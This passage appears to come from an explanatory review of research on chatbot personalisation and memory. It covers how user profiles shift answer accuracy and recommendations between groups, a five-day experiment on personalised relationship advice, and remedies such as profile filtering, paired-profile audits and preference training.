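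The researchers also simulated users by adding chat histories or written profiles. Scores on 514 exam questions varied between these users by roughly as much as the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Recommendations varied even more with written profiles than with real accounts, so simulated users may need adjusting before they can stand in for real ones.

Wang and colleagues measured how much answers varied, but not whether one group of users got worse answers. A study that compares accuracy between groups on real accounts would fill the most obvious gap in this research.

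### What users gained over five days

The risks of a profile would be easier to accept if personalisation clearly helped. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in September, describes a randomised experiment on this. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had no personal information.

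People noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect on most outcomes. As the days went by, all three groups found the chatbot more useful and competent and felt closer to it, at similar rates. Personalisation made no significant difference to how creepy people found the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information.

Personalisation had some drawbacks. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. That can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, although having the same instructions to personalise its replies may have been enough to put people off. The rate at which the memory group revealed personal facts also grew faster,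 although they didn't report sharing more.

The survey group had one possible benefit. Its members remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts for advice as before, while people in the other two groups became less comfortable asking other people.

The experiment covered only five days of set topics, so it can't show what a year of ordinary use would do. Relationship advice also may not be where memory helps most, since remembering a user's allergies or half-finished project has more obvious value. The experiment didn't compare the quality of advice between social groups.

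### Keeping irrelevant facts out

The simplest remedy is to give the model only the facts that a question needs. None of these studies tests such a system. The closest evidence is Fang and colleagues' comparison of results with and without profiles. Leaving out the whole profile raised Llama 3.2's score by about 20 points but lowered GPT-OSS's by about 6.

Withholding facts about users doesn't guarantee equal service. In Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, requests with no sign of race got recommendations much like those for White users. Other users therefore had to reveal their race to get suggestions as well matched as those White users got without mentioning theirs. Filtering stored facts also doesn't remove the user's writing style. Software could rewrite every request in a neutral style, but Van Koevering and Field point out that this might override what some users want.

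A developer can instead keep the profile and tell the model not to let the profile affect its reasoning or safety. In Vijjini and colleagues' tests, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's bias score from 3.53 to 1.84. However, such instructions often made the model less useful overall, so treatment became more equal partly because the model served people worse.

### Auditing with paired profiles

Fang and colleagues recommend that, before releasing a memory feature, developers check for accuracy gaps between groups using questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. Developers ask the model each question twice, with profiles that differ only in the user's group, which makes small gaps much easier to detect.

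Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions and gets about 80% right. On 60 of them it is right only with profile A, and on 30 only with profile B. The gap is 30/2,000, or 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(60 + 30) / 2,000 ≈ 0.47 points

so the gap is about 3.2 standard errors. If each profile had received its own random set of 2,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.26 points, and chance could easily have explained the same gap.

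The two January 2026 papers imply that a developer would need to repeat such a comparison with names, chat histories and different writing styles, preferably through the finished app. An audit also doesn't fix the problems it finds. OpenAI added its name test to its internal evaluations so that its teams could track and reduce stereotypes.

### Further training

Ordinary training to make a model helpful removes some bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of their training, on a selection of tasks. Gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer afterwards. In one example, the question was "What is 44:4". The earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave an answer about a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and about chromosomes when the user was named Anthony. The finished model's answer for both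 names was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

There is less evidence on training aimed specifically at profiles. Vijjini and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Ordinary DPO lowered the bias score of a Mistral model from 3.60 to 3.27. Adding random user identities to the training prompts lowered it only a little further, to 3.17.

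Fang and colleagues chose their training pairs more deliberately, giving each question a random user profile that had nothing to do with it. The preferred answer had to be correct, show no influence from the profile and state that the profile was irrelevant. They trained two very small models on just 500 examples.

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, before | After | Qwen3 1.7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
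| Emotional understanding, with profiles | 53.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| Advantaged minus disadvantaged (points) | 5.5 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| General knowledge | 55.7% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 58.8% |

The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank in both models, though in Gemma it also reversed. Unlike the instruction to ignore the profile, the training made answers more accurate. Both models got worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned to disregard part of the prompt. The researchers didn't test whether the models could still use a profile when the user wanted them to. A model that had learned to ignore every profile would do well on the first two rows of the table.
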